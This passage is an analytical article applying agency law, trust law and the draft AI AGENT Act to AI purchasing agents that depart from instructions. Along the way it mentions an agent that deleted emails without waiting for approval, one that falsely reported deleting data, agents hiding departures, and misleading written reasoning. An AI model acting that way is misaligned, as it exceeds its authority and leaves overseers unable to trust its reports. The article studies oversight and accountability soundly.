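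A developer can only learn the real proportions by having someone check a sample of records from real orders, including orders nobody complained about. Complaints alone would overrepresent refusals and underrepresent severe failures, because users notice a refusal immediately, while the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated more severe failures as harder to notice.

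## Accountability after a departure

A developer can sample past orders to learn how often its AI agents go wrong, but a principal needs to hear about a particular departure in time to respond. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that it knows or should know, if they are material to its work or if it has reason to know that the principal would want them. A clinic manager who has banned other suppliers would want to know that the agent has ordered from one. The main exception is for facts that the agent has a superior duty to keep from the principal, such as another client's secrets.

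### Who pays for an unauthorized purchase

Under section 8.09, an agent may act only within its actual authority, and one who exceeds it is liable to the principal for any resulting loss, even if the agent meant well. Suppose a human purchasing agent buys 300 doses from supplier T at $38 each in a final sale, and the manager refuses to use them. If the clinic can resell them for only $30 each, the agent may owe it $2,400.

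The clinic may have to pay T even though it never authorized the purchase. If the clinic had let the agent order from T for years and never told T about the ban, T could reasonably assume that the agent still had authority, and a court would probably hold the clinic to the contract. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If the clinic had given T no reason to assume this, T could usually sue the agent for wrongly implying that it had authority.

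An agent who departs from an instruction and gets lucky causes no loss, but still acts without authority. DeMott's example is a literary agent who signs a contract before learning that the author has extended the agent's authority. The author was already willing to let the agent sign, but the agent had heard nothing that could support a reasonable belief that it had authority. The agent would have signed even if the author had decided the opposite.

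Developers who train AI agents should treat luck the same way. Suppose an agent buys without permission whenever it is 90% sure the manager would approve, and it is right nine times out of ten. If the developer scores only the results, nine of the ten purchases will be rewarded and the agent will learn to keep guessing. To teach it to ask first, the developer has to mark down every purchase made without permission, including those the manager approves of.

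### When the principal says yes afterwards

The author can still ratify the contract. Ratification gives an unauthorized act the legal effect it would have had if the agent had been authorized from the start. A principal can ratify in words or by conduct, for example by accepting the publisher's advance.

Ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware of material facts, unless the principal knew that some were missing and went ahead anyway. If the author says "fine" without having heard that the contract gives away the film rights, the author can generally still back out. The author also did not ratify the contract by extending the agent's authority, because the contract did not exist yet.

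The principal also has to accept or reject the whole transaction. If T sold the doses only as part of a two-year contract, a manager who knows this can't keep the doses and reject the contract. And if T withdraws from an unauthorized sale before the manager approves it, the manager can no longer hold T to it.

Under section 4.02 of the Restatement, a principal who ratifies a purchase to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible for it. Suppose the only doses left cost $43 each, and the agent buys 300, exceeding the manager's limit by $900. When the manager finds out, the sale is final and patients are about to arrive, so keeping the doses is the cheapest option, and the manager can do so without excusing the agent.

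Software makes it easy to collect approvals that mean little. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, warns that providers can force users to approve an AI agent's actions afterwards, so that a harmful outcome looks like the user's own decision. If the agent's summary leaves out a two-year contract, the user's click on "OK" should not ratify the contract.

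### Excusing an honest mistake

A reasonable departure can still go badly. Section 61 of the English Trustee Act 1925 lets a court excuse a trustee from some or all personal liability for a breach of trust if the trustee acted honestly and reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused". The court can also excuse the trustee for not asking it for directions first.

*Perrins v Bellamy* (1899) arose under an earlier version of this rule. The trustees had sold leasehold houses because their solicitor wrongly advised them that they had the power to sell. A beneficiary sued because the sale reduced her income, but the court excused the trustees. Excusing a trustee leaves the beneficiaries with the loss, so judges have reason to do it sparingly. They have generally been less willing to excuse professional trustees, who charge for their work.

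Section 61 is a good model for reviewing an AI agent's decisions, even though the agent has no personal liability for a court to excuse. If developers treat every departure that ends badly as a failure, their agents may learn to hide departures. A fairer review would consider what the agent knew, whether it could have asked, and whether it reported the departure honestly. An agent that concealed a departure should fail that review even if the purchase turned out well.

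### An AI agent has nothing to lose

Human agents follow these rules partly because they fear the consequences of breaking them. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents are not ready to be agents in the legal sense. One of their main reasons is that software has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it.

*Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a seller who wants an agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent refuses because they could lose their licence or be sued by the buyers. An AI agent refuses only if it has been given safeguards against fraud.

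The obvious alternative, suing the companies behind the AI agent, can be difficult. Several companies may have shaped its behaviour, and Cheong and colleagues point out that without internal logs, an outsider can't tell whether a harmful action resulted from too little testing, a risk that a company knowingly took, or a restriction it added to prevent something worse. The threat of liability may even make the evidence harder to get. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers may respond by discarding logs or splitting a system across jurisdictions. Their terms of service also often cap damages or require arbitration.

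Employers normally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this rule fits AI agents, because courts decide what is within that scope by considering things like drunkenness and personal motives. *Agents Aren’t Agents* suggests treating every wrong an AI agent commits as within the scope, which would make the provider fully responsible. That would be simple, but someone would still have to decide whether the agent did wrong or reasonably followed an ambiguous instruction.

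A more basic objection is that an AI agent may lack the abilities these duties require. An agent can't report accurately unless it knows what it has done. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text it was working from. They also cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reached its answer. An AI agent can therefore make a false report without intending to deceive.

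Kolt argues that the three usual ways of controlling agents, incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might all fail with AI agents, because these agents work at unprecedented speed and scale and people can't interpret their decisions. An AI agent doing a purchasing clerk's job may take thousands of steps in a day, too many for a manager to look through the way they could look through the clerk's emails.

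The point about assets seems weaker than the point about self-knowledge. Many human employees couldn't pay for a serious mistake either, but their employers can, and so have a reason to supervise them. Desai and Riedl mention a similar case involving software, in which Air Canada had to answer for a customer-service program that promised a price the airline did not want to offer. Employer liability might even work better with software in one respect, because a company that loses a lawsuit over one AI agent can restrict or retrain every copy.

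This only works if the company knows how to fix the fault. *Agents Aren’t Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency whose AI agent defames rival authors while pitching a client's manuscript. The agency has a strong incentive to stop the defamation and invests in monitoring, but it may fail because nobody understands the behaviour of large language models well enough.

### Using the law as a specification

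Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification for engineers to meet, but they agree that developers should not apply it directly to software. For example, an engineer can make the payment system reject any order above the limit instead of threatening an agent that might overspend. They say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining people. They also find that computer science currently has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include one when they train models. They want AI agents to explain their actions so users can tell when and how to reverse them.

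Cheong and colleagues describe much the same change as a problem. A duty is a standard for assessing a human agent's judgment, but for an AI agent, they write, it becomes "a design specification" that someone has to anticipate and encode in advance.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much anyone can specify beforehand. A list of suppliers and a price cap are easy to encode, but a justified departure is much harder because it usually responds to something the instruction's writer didn't foresee. Engineers can still take useful goals from agency law, such as promptly telling the principal about a departure, without predicting every event that might justify one. But an AI agent's explanation is useful only if it is true, and the evidence about false reports and misleading reasoning is the strongest challenge to Desai and Riedl's proposal.

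### Records, notice and ways to undo a mistake

Since a lawsuit can't frighten an AI agent, its principal needs other ways to catch and correct a bad departure. The most basic is a record that someone else can check. Human agents already have to keep accounts of the money they handle for their principals. An AI agent that departs from an instruction should also record:

- the exact instruction
- the purpose it inferred, and its evidence for that purpose
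- the circumstances that it thought justified departing
- the alternatives it rejected
- its attempts to get permission

The agent should write down its reasons for departing from an instruction before it acts. If it writes them afterwards, it may already know the outcome and adjust its reasons to fit.

The software around the agent should record the messages the agent received, the prices it saw and the calls it made, separately from the agent's own account. If the agent writes that it phoned the manager's deputy at 4:20 p.m. and the phone system shows no call, the manager has reason to doubt the agent's reports. The clinic should keep its own copy of both records, because the company that supplied the agent might be tempted to delete an embarrassing one.

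Courts could hold missing records against the company that should have kept them. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. Similarly, in trust law, courts generally resolve doubts against a trustee who has kept poor accounts.

Prompt notice matters because the chance to correct a mistake may not last. Suppose the clinic can cancel an order with T until noon on Friday. If the agent reports the order at 5 p.m. on Thursday, people at the clinic have 19 hours to cancel it, but if the agent waits until 11 a.m. on Friday, they have only one hour.

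Even immediate notice may be useless if nobody can undo the agent's action. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which a security researcher at Meta asked her AI agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails from her inbox anyway. Its developer could have made the deletions reversible by having the agent move emails to a folder that kept them for 30 days.

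### A duty of loyalty for companies

Companies may not adopt these safeguards voluntarily, because good records can be expensive and embarrassing. In an August 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy consumer AI agents, since the software itself has no assets to pay a judgment. They model the duty on agency law but don't expect courts to impose it on their own, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty.

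The duty would include at least four obligations:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's choices.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
- They would need informed consent to use data from the agent's work for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions.
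- They would get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The last obligation would prevent some unauthorized purchases. But the duty as a whole would apply only while an agent acts within the scope of its delegated authority. An agent that departs from its instructions by buying from a banned supplier has arguably left that scope, and it would be odd if the company's duty ended at that point.

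A separate recommendation covers this case better. It would require companies to report harmful incidents, including unauthorized actions and major departures from users' instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Companies would have less time to report more severe incidents. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think private lawsuits would be enough, even if Congress allowed them, because users often can't tell when an agent has been disloyal and each typically loses only a little.

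### The AI AGENT Act

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which would put similar duties into federal law. The act would let people use AI agents on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and would require providers of those agents to register with the FTC.

Section 3(g) lists the agent's duties. An agent may not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits itself at the user's expense, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or "is inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records of its actions, and show those records to the user on request.

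The draft doesn't explain what an agent should do when a user's directions and expectations conflict. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a birthday present only from one particular shop, and the shop cancels the order. Buying the present elsewhere might match the shopper's expectations, but it would violate the directions. Read literally, the draft forbids any action that conflicts with either the directions or the expectations, with no exception for emergencies, so the agent should not buy the present elsewhere.

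Its rule on records is also too weak. The agent has to record its actions but not its reasons, and the user has to ask to see the record. Section 3(g) does not expressly require the agent to report a departure, although a prudent person would presumably do so. Section 8.11 of the Restatement would require a report.

Under the draft, users can't waive these duties through a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent", so a provider could not escape them by adding an approval button. A user could probably still accept a particular purchase afterwards, but the draft doesn't mention such ratification.

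Section 3(g) addresses the software, but the provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations counts against the provider. The FTC could remove the provider from the register or seek fines, treating each affected user as a separate violation. These penalties would be useful against a hidden $25 overcharge affecting a million people, but less clearly so against one disastrous purchase, which might not amount to a pattern.

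Warner introduced the Act as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, although Genasci Smith and colleagues still describe it as a discussion draft. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. For human agents, the rules on authority and ratification settle both questions.

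The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January. Other legislators want to address liability more directly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is planning a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

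### What the clinic's agent should report

Warner's bill would probably not cover the clinic's order, since a vaccine supplier is unlikely to have 50 million customers. The clinic therefore needs its own rules for what the AI agent reports.

Suppose supplier S recalls its vaccine on Thursday while the manager is on a flight, and the agent places an order with T that the clinic can cancel. It should immediately send the manager and the deputy a message like this:

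> At 4:40 p.m. I ordered 300 doses from T at $38 each, $11,400 in total. You had told me to buy only from S, but S has recalled its batch and has no more until next week, and T expected to sell out by 5 p.m. I called you, your deputy and the front desk but reached nobody who could decide. T sent us a bad batch last year, and I have not yet confirmed that this one is safe. We can cancel free of charge until noon tomorrow. I will cancel at 11:30 a.m. unless one of you tells me to keep the order.

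The second sentence is the most important, because it identifies the instruction the agent departed from. "Good news, I've found vaccine for Monday" would also be true, but a manager who read it on the way out of the airport might not realize there was a decision to make. The agent's message also gives the main reason to cancel.

If the manager answers "keep it", that ratifies the order only as the agent's message described it. If the message left out a clause in T's terms that commits the clinic to another 300 doses next month, the manager hasn't ratified that commitment, so the agent needs to read the terms before writing to the manager.

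The report may go out of date. If T writes at 8 p.m. that free cancellation now ends at midnight, the agent should tell the manager and the deputy at once, and cancel before midnight if neither replies.

The log can hold the details, including the recall notice, T's terms and the times of the calls. It should also include the old email that led the agent to think the bad batch was why the manager had banned other suppliers, and label that explanation a guess. If the real reason was a legal dispute with T, the manager can then see where the agent went wrong and correct both the order and the agent's understanding.

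The agent should also report opportunities it passed up. If T had offered only a final sale and the agent had declined, it would have obeyed its instructions, but the manager would still want to know, because T might have a few doses left and the manager might want a different rule for next time.
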